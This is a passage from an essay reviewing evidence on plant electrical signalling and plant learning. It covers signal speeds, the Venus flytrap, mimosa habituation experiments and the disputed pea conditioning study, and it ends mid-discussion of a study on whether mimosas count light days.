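Mallatt and colleagues report that action potentials travel at 0.04 to 0.6 metres per second in plants and 0.5 to 100 in animals, so the fastest plant signals just overlap the slowest nerve signals. Robinson and Draguhn repeat the range, and neither paper breaks it down by species or organ. The Venus flytrap is within the plant range, at around 0.2 metres per second according to *Plant Bioelectronics and Biohybrids*. The mimosa leaf is below it, at about 0.0055 metres per second, a seventh of the lowest figure. The signal in leaf-closing is therefore even slower compared with nerve signals than these critics claimed. Part of the gap between the mimosa and the plant range may come from where researchers placed their electrodes, since the mimosa figure is for the thin spine of a cut leaf and a stem or leaf stalk might conduct faster. That is a guess, and testing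 it would take recordings from several parts of one plant.

The difference is larger after a wound. Human slow pain fibres conduct at 0.5 to 2 metres per second. Mallatt and colleagues give a speed of about 0.001 metres per second for variation potentials, which is 500 to 2,000 times slower.

| Signal | Speed (metres per second) | Time to cover 5 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest animal nerves | 100 | 0.00005 s |
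| Slow human pain fibres | 0.5–2 | 0.0025–0.01 s |
| Plant action potentials, usual range | 0.04–0.6 | 0.008–0.125 s |
| Venus flytrap, after a touch | about 0.2 | 0.025 s |
| Thale cress, root to root after a wound | about 0.075 | 0.07 s |
| Mimosa leaf, after a touch | about 0.0055 | 0.9 s |
| Variation potentials, usual figure | about 0.001 | 5 s |

The usual speed given for variation potentials now looks low. In *MCA1 mechanosensitive channels enable fast communication of wound signals between lateral roots*, Baudon, Brodersen and colleagues (2026) put electrodes into cells of two neighbouring side roots of thale cress, wounded one root and timed the delay before the voltage changed in the other. The signal travelled at about 75 millimetres per second, and they cite similar speeds, tens of millimetres per second, for wound signals between leaves. At 75 millimetres per second, the signal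 is 7 to 27 times slower than those in slow pain fibres, a smaller gap than the usual figure gives.

The faster signal is less like a nerve's, though. Baudon and colleagues used a laser to create tiny bubbles inside root cells, which grow when the pressure around them falls. The bubbles grew after a wound to a neighbouring root. The researchers conclude that a drop in pressure travels from the wound, and that cells at the far end convert it into a voltage change. To explain why the pressure reached its lowest point well after the voltage had changed, they suppose that the first small drop already opens the channels fully. The response also faded with distance, and they could detect it only up to 5 millimetres from a large wound, whereas a nerve renews its action potential along the way, so the signal arrives undiminished.

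Plant tissue also usually needs a long pause between action potentials, and Mallatt and colleagues report that a new variation potential can follow the last only after ten minutes to several hours. A neuron can fire many times a second and registers a stronger stimulus mainly by firing more often, which a plant limited to one signal every ten minutes cannot do.

A plant can register the severity of a wound in the size and duration of its electrical response. When Baudon and colleagues pricked a single root cell, its voltage changed by about 49 millivolts. When they damaged the whole width of the root, the voltage changed by about 91 millivolts and took more than five times as long to recover. Calcium rose to a similar peak after both wounds but took about twice as long to fall after the larger one. Mallatt and colleagues treat coding by spike frequency as necessary for consciousness in animals.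 Graded signals can also carry information, and the rods and cones of the human eye use them, but the cells that carry the message from the eye to the brain fire spikes.

### Synapses

Most signals in an animal's nervous system pass from one neuron to the next at chemical synapses. The first cell releases transmitter molecules from small packets called vesicles, and the molecules act on receptors in the next cell. The effect often lasts a few milliseconds, covers less than a thousandth of a millimetre and runs in only one direction.

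Baluška and colleagues proposed that the end walls between cells in the growing root, where the proteins actin and myosin gather, are the plant equivalent of synapses. In their account, the growth hormone auxin collects in vesicles there and passes to the next cell as a neurotransmitter would. Robinson and Draguhn reply that nobody has shown vesicles fusing with the membrane more often at these walls, or action potentials starting there, and that experiments have ruled out the vesicle account of auxin. They also object that proponents first wrote of "immunological" plant synapses, where a plant cell meets a fungus or bacterium, and later gave the term an electrical meaning that the original evidence did not support.

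In 2021, Pedro Mediano and colleagues proposed a stronger candidate, plasmodesmata, the fine pores that join neighbouring plant cells. Some animal neurons are also joined by channels, called electrical synapses or gap junctions. Plasmodesmata do conduct current, since experimenters in 1967 injected it into one cell of the green alga *Nitella* and detected it in the next. In higher plants they conduct about a hundred times less well, and current leaks away at each step, so Robinson and Draguhn conclude that a signal spreading passively through them would soon die out.

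The critics' objection that the plant pore is leaky is weaker than it sounds. They compare the pore with a nerve fibre, which conducts without loss, but the fair comparison is with the gap junction between two cells, which by their own description also weakens a signal strongly. Their stronger reply is that gap junctions also connect cells in the heart, smooth muscle and liver, so even a perfect plant equivalent would not make the phloem a nervous system.

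### How a Venus flytrap counts

The Venus flytrap is the best example of a plant using action potentials for something people associate with nerves. Each half of the trap has a few trigger hairs, and bending one fires an action potential. *How (not) to Talk to a Plant*, which applies the mathematics of simple computing machines to plant signals, reports that one action potential has no visible effect and two close the trap. Three start production of the hormone jasmonic acid, which prepares the trap for digestion, and more than five increase that preparation. A struggling insect hits the hairs repeatedly, which a raindrop probably would not do.

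The plant stores the first touch as calcium. *A liquid metal-based module emulating the intelligent preying logic of flytrap* describes the process: a touch raises calcium inside the cells, the level then falls, and a second touch adds to whatever is left. If the total passes a threshold, the trap shuts. Suppose each touch adds one unit of calcium and the level decays with a time constant of 30 seconds. When a second touch comes t seconds after the first, the total is

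C = 1 + e^(−t/30)

With a threshold of 1.37, the trap closes if the second touch comes within 30 seconds. A second touch after 10 seconds brings the total to 1.72, which closes the trap, but one after 60 seconds brings it only to 1.14. The constants are invented to match the limit that biologists observe, but they show how a leaky store alone could keep a trace of a touch for half a minute.

Suda and colleagues gave flytraps a protein that glows in the presence of calcium, a method later used in the mimosa, and saw the calcium signal spread from the touched hair across the trap. One touch did not close the trap, but two within 30 seconds did. In *A single touch can provide sufficient mechanical stimulation to trigger Venus flytrap* (2020), Burri, Saikia and colleagues found an exception. Their model predicted that one touch can sometimes fire two action potentials, and they used a microrobot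 to measure how the hair has to bend. A long, slow push can also build up enough calcium. The trap therefore responds to accumulated calcium, which in ordinary use works like a count of touches.

Calvo defines integration as combining information to decide on a response. The flytrap's electrical signals do this in a small way, which is evidence against the critics' more sweeping claims. Robinson and Draguhn answer that these action potentials stay within one trap, so they cannot contribute to processing across the whole plant. Each trap keeps its own total, and a mimosa leaf similarly still folds after it is cut off. Keeping a running total with a few thresholds is also a modest achievement, since a rain gauge that tips when full holds a total too.

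### Wounds and touches in thale cress

Thale cress has no trap to close and, according to Hedrich and Kreuzer, lacks the all-or-nothing action potential, which is a problem for any general theory of plant nervous systems based on that signal. Its leaves still respond to wounds elsewhere on the plant. When Mousavi and colleagues damaged one leaf, they recorded voltage changes in others, which then made a form of jasmonate, a hormone that switches on defences. *Systemic acquired resistance*, a 2026 review, identifies these signals as variation potentials that depend on two channels, GLR3.3 and GLR3.6.

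Plants have glutamate receptor-like (GLR) channels, which are related to the receptors that detect glutamate, a major transmitter in animal brains. Robinson and Draguhn think this resemblance is misleading as evidence that plant signaling is neuron-like. In plants, GLR proteins are mainly on membranes inside the cell, where they probably control the release of calcium. Shared molecules prove little in any case, since human blood platelets also have glutamate receptors.

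Baudon and colleagues puffed glutamate onto one side root and recorded a voltage change in another, but two other substances that damaged cells release had no effect at a distance. In mutants without the two GLR channels, a wound to a neighbouring root produced only about 40% of the expected voltage change. Losing MCA1, a channel that opens in response to mechanical strain, had a similar effect. The team proposes that MCA1 detects the drop in pressure and lets in a little calcium, and that the GLR channels amplify it.

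Glutamate acts as a message in plants, as Robinson and Draguhn already granted for wounds, but not in the way it does at a synapse. The root cells took about 22 seconds to respond fully to a puff of glutamate applied directly to them, and no one has found a plant cell that releases glutamate onto a particular neighbour in precise, millisecond doses. It is also still unclear how the wound signal sets off the hormone response. The two explanations offered for the mimosa's wound signal, a pressure change and a released chemical, both remain possible here too, and glutamate itself is now a candidate for Ricca's chemical.

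A plant's record of a wound is mostly chemical. Five hours after Baudon and colleagues crushed a root, neighbouring roots still showed activity in genes for defence hormones. Calcium signals also leave a shorter-lived effect. The team gave roots a light-activated channel that admits calcium, flashed blue light at them twenty times over about ten minutes and then wounded them. The wound changed the voltage by 27 millivolts, compared with 84 in control plants. Roots with a different light-activated channel, which changed the voltage without the same calcium pulses, responded normally. The weaker response was therefore due to the earlier calcium pulses rather than the earlier voltage changes.

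Harmless touch also sets off chemical signals in plants. In *A sequential MAP kinase cascade regulates mechanical signalling*, Tran, Darwish and colleagues (2026) brushed thale cress seedlings and tracked the effects on their proteins and genes. Within 60 seconds, three kinds of enzyme, called MAP kinases, switched on in sequence, each activating the next by attaching phosphate to it. This chain ultimately activates about 800 genes. In mutants without the middle link, touch produced almost none of the usual changes in protein phosphorylation. Activation of the last enzymes had largely faded after 20 minutes, but repeated touching stunts thale cress, and mutants with a broken chain were stunted less.

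In *Snabb signal styr växternas svar på beröring* (Delaryd, 2026), Olivier Van Aken of the Lund group said that biologists had known for more than 25 years that mechanical stimulation activates these enzymes, but not what set them off. Delaryd describes the signal as spreading through the plant. Tran and colleagues traced a series of reactions inside cells, which is different from a signal running along a tissue.

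The Lund study describes a touch response that has little in common with a nerve signal. The plant doesn't move or fire a classic action potential when lightly touched. Instead, the touch activates a chain of enzymes within a minute, of a kind also found in yeasts and animal cells, and the plant's growth changes as a result. The same enzymes respond to wounding, so at this step, at least, the plant handles a harmless touch and an injury in much the same way, whereas animals have separate nerve endings for damage.

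### Branching and the "root brain"

Neurons form dense networks. According to Mallatt and colleagues, an average neuron in the human brain contacts about 10,000 others. Phloem runs mostly in straight bundles, with cross-links between them in older tissue. Calvo and colleagues compared this mesh to a neural network, but young stems and seedlings lack the cross-links, and they do much of the bending and searching that proponents of plant consciousness cite as evidence. Robinson and Draguhn add that a tree's phloem cells seldom work for more than a year before they become bark, and that mosses respond to their surroundings without any phloem.

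Other proponents look for the centre in the root. Charles Darwin noted in 1880 that the root tip can direct growth, and Baluška and colleagues have since described a zone just behind the tip as a "brain-like command center". Mallatt and colleagues object that the cells there are immature, whereas working neurons are mature and specialised. They add that the cells do not stay in the zone long enough to build a stable network, since in a growing maize root they all move into the next zone about every 4.7 hours.

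That number comes from a personal communication by Wendy Silk, who developed methods for tracking root growth, so a reader cannot look it up. The general point does not depend on it, since continuous growth pushes cells out of the zone whether it is fast or slow. A proponent could reply that a pattern of activity might outlast the cells that carry it, but someone would first have to find such a pattern. Calvo and Trewavas have given up the idea of a command centre and suggest that consciousness arises from the plant's tissues acting together.

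### Is there any feedback?

In animals, conscious processing seems to go with heavy two-way signaling between brain areas, though whether experience requires this is a separate dispute. Mallatt and colleagues say that researchers have documented forward signals in plants but never this kind of integrating feedback, in the phloem or anywhere else.

The claim would be false if taken broadly. In legumes, roots and shoots exchange signals to control how many nitrogen-fixing nodules form. Mallatt and colleagues discuss this case but set it aside because most of the steps use peptides instead of electricity. The calcium that dampens a root's later response to wounding is also feedback, but it is local, as in a thermostat. *Ether anesthetics prevents touch-induced trigger hair calcium-electrical signals excite the Venus flytrap* reports that each of the flytrap's trigger hairs can send an action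 potential and receive one from another hair. However, this is a single wave spreading over a surface, and the receiving hair does not send back an altered signal.

The narrow claim, that plants have no electrical loops between distant tissues, rests on nobody having found one. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard people have looked. Robinson and Draguhn write that nothing is known about electrical conduction in the phloem's cross-links, the obvious place for a loop. They also say it is unclear whether signals can travel both ways at once in the same phloem cell, although slow waves do run from young leaves to old ones and from old to young. Mallatt and colleagues argue against the proponents by warning that plant signalling is far less well understood than animal signalling, but that warning applies equally to a confident "no".

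The slow recovery of plant tissue is a better argument against signalling loops than the lack of findings. If tissue needs at least ten minutes after one variation potential before it can produce another, a leaf's reply to another leaf by the same route has to wait that long, whereas parts of a brain exchange signals many times a second. Action potentials with short recovery times, like the flytrap's, would allow a quicker exchange, so a loop would be easiest to find there. Biologists can already record from a single sugar-carrying cell through an aphid's feeding tube. They could make one such recording on each side of a cross-link, stimulate each side in turn and see whether the second signal changes the first.

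## Can a mimosa learn, or only react?

A folded mimosa leaf is safer from insects but gathers less light. Closing cuts photosynthesis by up to 40%, according to a 1977 measurement by Hoddinott that much of the later work relies on. The plant risks another bite if a leaf reopens too early and makes less sugar if it reopens too late. A fixed reaction would run the same course every time regardless of this trade-off, but the mimosa's leaf-closing varies, and some researchers think the plant also learns which disturbances to ignore.

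### The same touch, a different response

In *Applying Behavioral-Ecological Theory to Plant Defense*, Jensen, Dill and Cahill (2011) timed how quickly leaves reopened on six potted mimosas in a greenhouse. They varied the light with shade cloth and lamps, prodded one leaf, shook the pot until the others closed, and measured the prodded leaf with callipers every minute. The leaf took roughly 3 to 13 minutes to regain three quarters of its original width, and longer in bright light than in dim light.

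The shaded plants reopened their leaves sooner. Energy supply alone would predict the opposite, because reopening uses energy and a brightly lit plant has more of it. Jensen and colleagues had expected their result because hungry animals leave their hiding places sooner. On this account, a shaded mimosa is short of sugar and reopens despite the greater risk of being bitten. The researchers also mention an explanation they did not test, which is that a closed leaf loses less water, and this may benefit the plant more in strong light.

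Reed-Guy, Gehris and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitive plant (Mimosa pudica) hiding time depends on individual and state*, found a similar dependence on light in wild plants on the Polynesian island of Mo'orea. Of 56 plants, they covered some with black rubbish bags for about six hours, covered others with clear bags and left the rest uncovered. Leaves on the plants that had been in black bags then stayed shut for less time than leaves in the other two groups. When the team wrapped only half of a plant in foil, the wrapped leaves behaved like the unwrapped ones. They concluded that how long a leaf stays shut depends on the condition of the whole plant, not of the single leaf. This conclusion is less secure than the result with the bags, because it relies on finding no difference, and covering half the leaves for half a day may not have starved the plant enough to produce one.

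Individual plants also differed consistently from one another. When the team touched the same leaf on each of 18 plants four times in a row, differences between plants accounted for 75% of the variation in how long the leaf stayed shut. *State dependence, personality, and plants* had reported similar consistency over several weeks in a greenhouse. Reed-Guy and colleagues write that plants "may have personality". But the differences between their wild plants could also come from variation in light and human disturbance where they grew, which the team did not measure.

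The mimosa's leaf-closing is adjustable, unlike a mousetrap's snap, but that alone doesn't show that the plant learns. Learning requires a record of earlier touches, and a response can depend on the plant's present state without one.

### What habituation requires

Habituation is the simplest kind of learning. *Habituation to pain*, a review of research on people, quotes the standard 2009 definition by Catharine Rankin and colleagues: a decrease in response to repeated stimulation "that does not involve sensory adaptation/sensory fatigue or motor fatigue". Sensory adaptation means that the sense organ becomes less sensitive, and motor fatigue means that whatever produces the movement tires. Someone who sleeps through passing trains has habituated to them if a quiet knock still wakes him, since his ears must be working.

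*Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)* lists several typical features of habituation. The response recovers after a rest. It declines faster with each new round of training, and faster when the stimuli are weak or close together. Two other commonly listed features matter a great deal for the mimosa. Habituation is normally at least partly specific to the stimulus that caused it. And after a different stimulus, the original one often triggers the response again for a while, which psychologists call dishabituation.

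Abramson and Chicas-Mosier (2016), in *Learning in Plants*, trace the observation to Wilhelm Pfeffer, who reported in 1873 that mimosa leaflets became less sensitive when he stimulated them repeatedly. The Indian physicist Jagadish Chandra Bose confirmed this with an automated apparatus and found that the leaflets needed a rest before they would close again. In the 1960s, experimenters let drops of water fall on a leaflet until it stopped closing, then touched it with a finger. The leaflet closed, so its joint was not worn out. But a finger probably presses harder than a drop of water, so the leaflet could simply have become less sensitive.

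Applewhite returned to the question in 1972, and later researchers disagree about what he found. Jensen and colleagues cite him as finding that mimosas habituate only if their leaflets have no time to reopen between touches, while Reed-Guy and colleagues cite him as finding that the plants do not habituate under that condition.

### 420 drops in a day

Most of the recent argument is about an experiment by Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014), reported in *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower*. They kept mimosas 6 to 8 cm tall under either dim or brighter lamps. To disturb a plant, they let its pot slide 15 cm down a steel rail onto foam shaped to stop it bouncing. One drop closed all the leaves. When they dropped a group of plants once in the morning and again eight hours later, the plants responded much the same way both times, so one drop was not enough to change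 the response.

They then trained 56 plants, 28 in each light. Every plant went through seven series of 60 drops within a day. The drops in a series came 5 or 10 seconds apart. The team measured the width of three leaves on each plant immediately before and after a series, and expressed the second width as a percentage of the first.

In the first series, leaves began to reopen after only four to six drops, while the drops continued. Later in the day, they were fully open by the end of a series and had stopped closing. The change was faster and more complete in dim light, which fits the idea that a plant short of light gains the most from keeping its leaves open when a knock is harmless.

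After the sixth series, the team shook each plant on a laboratory shaker at 250 turns a minute for 5 seconds, and the leaves closed. Ten minutes later the plant went through the last series of drops, and afterwards its leaves were as open as they had been before the shake.

Six days later, the team dropped the plants another 60 times. By the end of the series, plants in dim light were as open as they had been at the end of training, while those in brighter light had lost 23% of the effect. For the longest test, the team moved plants from one light level to the other, left them alone for 28 days and repeated the full day of training. At the end of the first series, plants that had moved to brighter light were about as open as before, and plants that had moved to dim light were more open than before.

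In that last test, thirteen plants were moved in each direction. The methods section lists five of each thirteen as controls, but the graph's caption lists six, so each result is based on only seven or eight trained plants.

Other teams who disturbed mimosas repeatedly saw no such decline.

| Experiment | Stimulus | Time between stimuli | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Prod, then shaken pot | 1 to 1.5 hours | No clear change in reopening time |
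| Reed-Guy and colleagues | Touch on one leaf | Until the leaf had reopened | Leaf stayed shut about 14 seconds longer each time |
| Reed-Guy and colleagues | Touch on one leaf | About 48 hours | No clear change |
| Gagliano and colleagues | 15 cm drop of the whole pot | 5 or 10 seconds | Leaves reopened and stopped closing |

*Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes*, a 2024 review, argues that the Polynesian result does not refute the falling-pot result, because the response depends on the strength and duration of the stimuli. That seems right, since four touches spread over 25 minutes are a different treatment from 60 drops in five minutes. Closely spaced stimuli produce faster habituation in animals. But they also tire a joint or dull a sensor faster, so the pattern in the table fits either explanation.

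### The trouble with measuring at the end

Gagliano and colleagues measured how open the leaves were at the end of a series of drops, not after each drop. Even an untrained plant began to reopen after four to six drops, so a leaf that is open after drop 60 may have closed at drop 1 and recovered over the next several minutes. The shake lasted only 5 seconds, and the team looked at the leaves straight afterwards. The leaves therefore had less time to reopen after the shake than during the drops, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the type of disturbance. The team remarked that trained leaves stopped closing altogether, which would rule out this explanation, but the published measurements do not include this.

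They concede the point for the six-day retest, writing that they cannot rule out that the plants had forgotten their training and habituated again within the 60 drops. As evidence for memory, they mention that some plants no longer closed fully on that day and that the others reopened after two or three drops instead of four to six. Counting the drops to reopening for every plant would have given much better evidence than the measurement they made, and would have needed only a video camera.

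Gagliano and colleagues think the 28-day test excludes quick relearning, but they took the same measurement in that test. In plants that had moved to brighter light, the leaves were about as open after the first series of the retest as after the last series a month earlier (P = 0.16), which the team interprets as memory. But the leaves were also about as open as after the very first series (P = 0.51), when the plants had no earlier training. A plant that had forgotten everything could have given the same result.

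The plants moved to dim light did become more open than before, but dim light has the same effect on untrained plants. The controls in this test received one drop rather than a series of 60, so the test cannot separate the effect of the earlier training from that of the new light. Separating them would have required untrained plants of the same age, given the full series in the same light. The claim that a mimosa remembers for a month is the paper's most surprising and also its least well supported.

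### Was the shake a fair test?

Gagliano and colleagues call the closing after the shake dishabituation. By the criteria of Rankin and colleagues, which they cite, this is the wrong name. Dishabituation would mean that the drops closed the leaves again after the shake, but the leaves were just as open after the next series of drops as before. The shake tested stimulus specificity, that is, whether a plant that ignores drops still responds to something else. The wrong label does little to weaken the case for habituation, since specificity is also a feature of habituation and is the one that shows the joint still works. But nobody knows whether the mimosa dishabituates, because the drops might have closed the leaves briefly after the shake, and a measurement after drop 60 would have missed it.

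Lincoln Taiz objects that the shake was a stronger stimulus than the drop. A sensor that has lost some sensitivity can miss a weak stimulus and still detect a strong one, so a response to the stronger stimulus doesn't show whether the plant had habituated or merely had a dulled sensor or a partly tired joint. Gagliano and colleagues themselves note that the novel stimulus in such tests is generally the more intense one. They report the height of the drop and the speed of the shaker, but not the force of either on a leaf.

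A rough calculation suggests that the objection is less obvious than it sounds. Suppose the pot falls freely through 15 cm and the foam stops it within 1 cm. Its average deceleration is then

a = g × (15 cm ÷ 1 cm) = 9.8 × 15 ≈ 150 m/s².

Suppose also that the shaker moves the plant in a circle with a radius of 1 cm, which is generous for a laboratory shaker. At 250 turns a minute, the acceleration is

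a = (2π × 250 ÷ 60)² × 0.01 ≈ 7 m/s².

By that measure, the drop was about twenty times stronger than the shaking. But a mimosa's touch-sensitive cells respond to pressure at the joint, and about twenty swings in 5 seconds could strain a joint more than one jolt does, especially if the leaf swung in time with the shaker. Someone would need to measure how far each one bends the joints to tell which was stronger for the plant.

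An experimenter could control for the strength of the stimulus by training one group of plants with drops and testing it with a shake, and training another group with shakes and testing it with a drop. If each group ignored only the stimulus it was trained with, a difference in strength could not explain both results.

In a 2017 commentary, Robert Biegler criticized the study on different grounds. He argued that the experiment had left several of the standard criteria untested and that motor fatigue might explain the result. In *Plants learn and remember*, Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski (2017) replied that they had never set out to test every criterion and that earlier mimosa studies had covered several of those they left out. They also argued that a plant with exhausted joints could not have folded completely on the shaker, and said that Biegler himself had acknowledged that fatigue does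 not easily explain all the data. They were disappointed that he had offered no new experiments.

The reply is persuasive about the joints but much less so about the sensors. Gagliano and colleagues write that the trained plants "responded again" to the drop after the shake, and so must still have perceived it. But that response was to stay open, and a plant that could no longer sense the drop would stay open too. The shake does not settle the matter either if different cells detect shakes and drops, as may be the case for pokes and puffs of air, because the cells that detect drops could be dulled while the others work normally.

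### Field plants, cold water and tired joints

Later studies help answer the question by changing the stimulus. *Memory and habituation to harmful and non-harmful stimuli in a field population* (2021) tested wild mimosas in Monteverde, Costa Rica, with either a very light, harmless stimulus or simulated damage by a leaf-eater, and recorded how far the leaflets closed and how long they took to reopen. The plants habituated to the light stimulus but not to the damage. Plants that had received the harmless stimulus 15 days earlier habituated faster the second time.

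The plant's different responses to harmless and harmful stimuli fit a useful defence, but a dulled sensor would also produce them, because damage is the stronger stimulus and sets off the additional wound signal. The faster relearning after 15 days is better evidence of learning. It is a typical feature of habituation, and it concerns speed, which the measurement of the falling pots did not include. The researchers say only that it suggests "possible long-term memory".

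*Habituation formation induced by repeated cold stimulation in Mimosa pudica* (Oh et al., 2026), presented at a neuroscience conference, reports the most informative of the newer experiments. Oh and colleagues repeatedly applied cold water to one spot and recorded the action potentials and the folding. Both responses weakened together, and by about the tenth application neither was detectable. A touch then restored both. In some cases, the treated spot remained less responsive to cold for more than a week. Tests with drugs that block the movement of ions showed that the decline depended on calcium entering the cells.

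The recordings show that the action potential itself is missing after training, so the plant loses the response before the signal starts, not in the joint. This rules out motor fatigue more convincingly than the shake did. It also makes the sensing cells a more likely site of the change, since cold and touch may well act on different ones. The role of calcium has a parallel in the thale cress roots whose response to a wound weakened after a series of calcium pulses.

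The standard definition of habituation is hard to apply to the mimosa. In animals, sensory adaptation and habituation differ largely in where the change occurs. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, whose gill reflex is the textbook case of habituation, much of the change occurs at the synapse between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron, while the sensory neuron keeps responding to touch. A mimosa has no such synapse between the cells that detect a stimulus and the tissue that carries the signal. If its record of past stimuli lies in the sensing cells, a strict reader of Rankin's definition will call the change adaptation. A biologist who cares about what the change does for the plant may still call it learning, since the effect is selective and can last more than a week. Ordinary sensory adaptation, such as that of the nose to a smell, usually passes within minutes or hours.

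A mimosa's response to touch can decline for different reasons. *Mechanisms and Plasticity in Leaves and Leaflets in a Creeping Legume*, the other Costa Rican field study, examined the drooping of the leaf stalk rather than the movement of the leaflets. The stalk moved most after the first touch and much less after the second, and its response did not recover after that. Habituation typically builds up over a series of touches, whereas this response dropped sharply at the second. The study's explanation, that the joint is short of energy and its ion channels reset slowly, fits this pattern well. Researchers who report habituation in mimosa therefore need to specify which joint they tested.

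Fatigue may also partly explain why mimosas stop folding their leaves when their pots are dropped repeatedly. *The transcriptional mechanism behind Mimosa pudica leaf folding*, which shares a co-author, Stefano Mancuso, with the 2014 study, used the same dropping method. Eight plants fell once, eight fell until their leaves stopped responding, and eight stayed undisturbed. Under lamps, both dropped groups turned light into chemical energy less efficiently than the undisturbed plants. The team suggests that a shortage of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, might limit both photosynthesis and folding. They call this speculative and did not measure ATP. Even one drop lowered the efficiency, so lower efficiency alone cannot explain why only the repeatedly dropped plants stopped folding.

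The same study found that one drop changed the activity of 789 gene transcripts and repeated dropping changed 4,907, including many from genes that respond to stress. The team suggests that some of these genes may help the plant keep a record of the drops, but they could equally reflect ten minutes of rough handling. The team did not take separate samples from the pulvinus, where a change in folding would most likely show.

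On the evidence so far, the mimosa does more than tire. Its response to a repeated harmless stimulus declines, but the leaf can still fold in response to a different one, and the decline sometimes persists for many days after a night's rest. It remains open whether this is habituation in the strict sense, because no experiment has ruled out a lasting change in the sensors. A good next step would be to repeat the drop experiments with the mimosas that Hagihara's team engineered to glow when calcium rises, and to film the leaflets at every drop. If the calcium signal still crossed the leaf while the leaflets stayed open, the sensors would not be the cause of the decline.

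### Peas in a maze

Habituation involves a single stimulus, while associative learning links two and is a much bolder claim to make about a plant. In classical conditioning, the kind of associative learning Ivan Pavlov studied, an animal learns that a neutral signal predicts something that matters to it. Pavlov's dogs heard a metronome before they were fed and began to salivate at the sound alone.

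The best-known attempt to show associative learning in a plant used garden peas. In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) grew pea seedlings in the dark, each at the bottom of a Y-shaped pipe. Blue light, which peas grow towards, replaced the food in Pavlov's experiments, and a small fan replaced the metronome. In each training session the fan blew alone for an hour, then together with the light for half an hour, and the light stayed on for another half-hour. There were three sessions a day for three days. For some seedlings the fan and light were always in the same arm of the Y, and for others always in opposite arms. The light changed sides between sessions so that a seedling could not do well by always growing to the same side.

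By the fourth day the seedlings had grown almost to the fork. The team left the light off and gave 26 of them the fan alone. They placed the fan so that seedlings using it as a guide would grow into one arm, and seedlings growing towards where they had last received light would grow into the other. Another 19 seedlings had neither fan nor light.

All 19 undisturbed seedlings grew into the arm where the light had last been. The seedlings exposed to the fan were in two groups of 13. When the fan had been on the same side as the light, 8 seedlings (62%) grew toward it, and when it had been on the opposite side, 9 (69%) grew away from it, for a total of 17 out of 26.

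Taken alone, 17 out of 26 is weak evidence, because if each seedling had chosen its arm at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in six. The case for learning depends on the contrast with the undisturbed plants, which never went the other way. But the breeze on the last day might instead have disrupted growth towards the light, scattering the seedlings between the arms. The team had checked that a fan neither attracts nor repels peas when both arms are lit, but a fan could still disturb a seedling's earlier bend towards the light.

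In a further experiment with 83 seedlings, the team shifted the daily temperature cycle so that some plants were trained during what their internal clock treated as day and others at other times. Most of the daytime plants again followed the fan, but only 47% and 20% did in the other two groups. Gagliano and colleagues conclude that peas learn only at the time of day when finding light is useful. However, the undisturbed plants in those two groups did not reliably grow towards the last light. The method needs that growth as its baseline, so the results from these groups are weak evidence for or against learning.

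### The failed replication

Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more seedlings and stricter scoring. The two people who ran the original experiment also scored it, whereas Markel had an outsider score the plants in random order, without knowing which treatment each had received.

The trained seedlings did not behave significantly differently from the undisturbed ones. Markel compared 61 trained seedlings with 60 controls when the fan and light had shared an arm (P = 0.34), and 42 with 40 when they had been on opposite sides (P = 0.39). The original study had found clear differences in both cases with groups of about ten.

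More surprisingly, Markel's undisturbed control seedlings had only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light, whereas all the original ones had done so. A seedling that barely follows the light has little response to transfer to a fan, so Markel's experiment had a poor chance of detecting learning. But if peas do not reliably follow the last hour of light, the contrast behind the original result disappears.

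Markel also added controls to test whether a fan disrupts growth towards the light, an effect the paper calls "fan-induced amnesia". The fan made no significant difference, but the seedlings hardly followed the light even without it, so this disruption could still explain the original experiment's results.

The two experiments differed in other ways. Markel could not obtain the original pea variety, Massey Gem, and used the closely related Green Arrow. The paper describes fan and light intensity as identical to the original, although Markel's fans were rated at 10,000 turns a minute and the original ones at 5,000. About 40% of the seedlings were excluded because they reached the fork too early or too late.

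Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that the replication was unsuitable for testing learning. They argued that, unlike Pavlov's food, which always made the dogs salivate, Markel's light did not always attract the peas. They suspected that stray light was the reason. Their own mazes had stood about 20 cm apart in a dark room, while Markel's stood close together in a small cabinet, where light could leak between mazes or reflect off the walls.

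Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, concedes that the closer spacing let in more background light but doubts that this mattered, since most of the light reaching a seedling came from the lamp in its own maze. After adjusting photographs of the two set-ups to the same brightness scale, Markel attributes most of the apparent difference in light to the cameras.

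In the response, Markel also asks how every control pea in the original experiment could have ended up in the predicted arm. Experiments on growth towards light usually shine it from one side for three hours or more, but in this one it lasted one hour, came mostly from above, and followed sessions in which it had come from the other arm. Thale cress seedlings raised in the dark have barely begun to bend after an hour. Peas also sway as they grow, which makes such a uniform result many hours later harder to explain. Markel still does not rule out that peas learn by association, and adds that learning would not by itself imply conscious experience.

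Researchers sympathetic to plant cognition have also struggled with the method. MINT Lab's *A case study of learning in plants* describes how Aditya Ponkshe, Paco Calvo and colleagues tried to replicate the pea experiment and identified 11 problems that anyone repeating it has to solve, from germinating and transplanting the seedlings to designing the apparatus. FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one attempt, Markel's, and classes it as failed. Mallatt and colleagues cite a review by Adelman of such experiments, mostly from the 1960s, which found both positive and negative results but no replication of any positive one.

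Associative learning in plants is therefore unproven, and no other argument should rely on the pea experiment. Even if its result held up, it would be weak evidence about the mimosa, because it concerns how peas grow over days rather than how a leaf responds to touch.

### Can a mimosa count days?

The latest claim about mimosa learning, in Vishton and Bartosh's *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?* (2025), also involves light. The researchers kept mimosas in a tent on a repeating three-day schedule, with the lights on for 12 hours on two days and off on the third. They recorded how much the plants moved in the dark hours before the lights were due. After about five rounds, the plants moved more before the days with light than before the dark day. The change came quickly at first and then levelled off, which Vishton compares to the learning curve of a laboratory rat.

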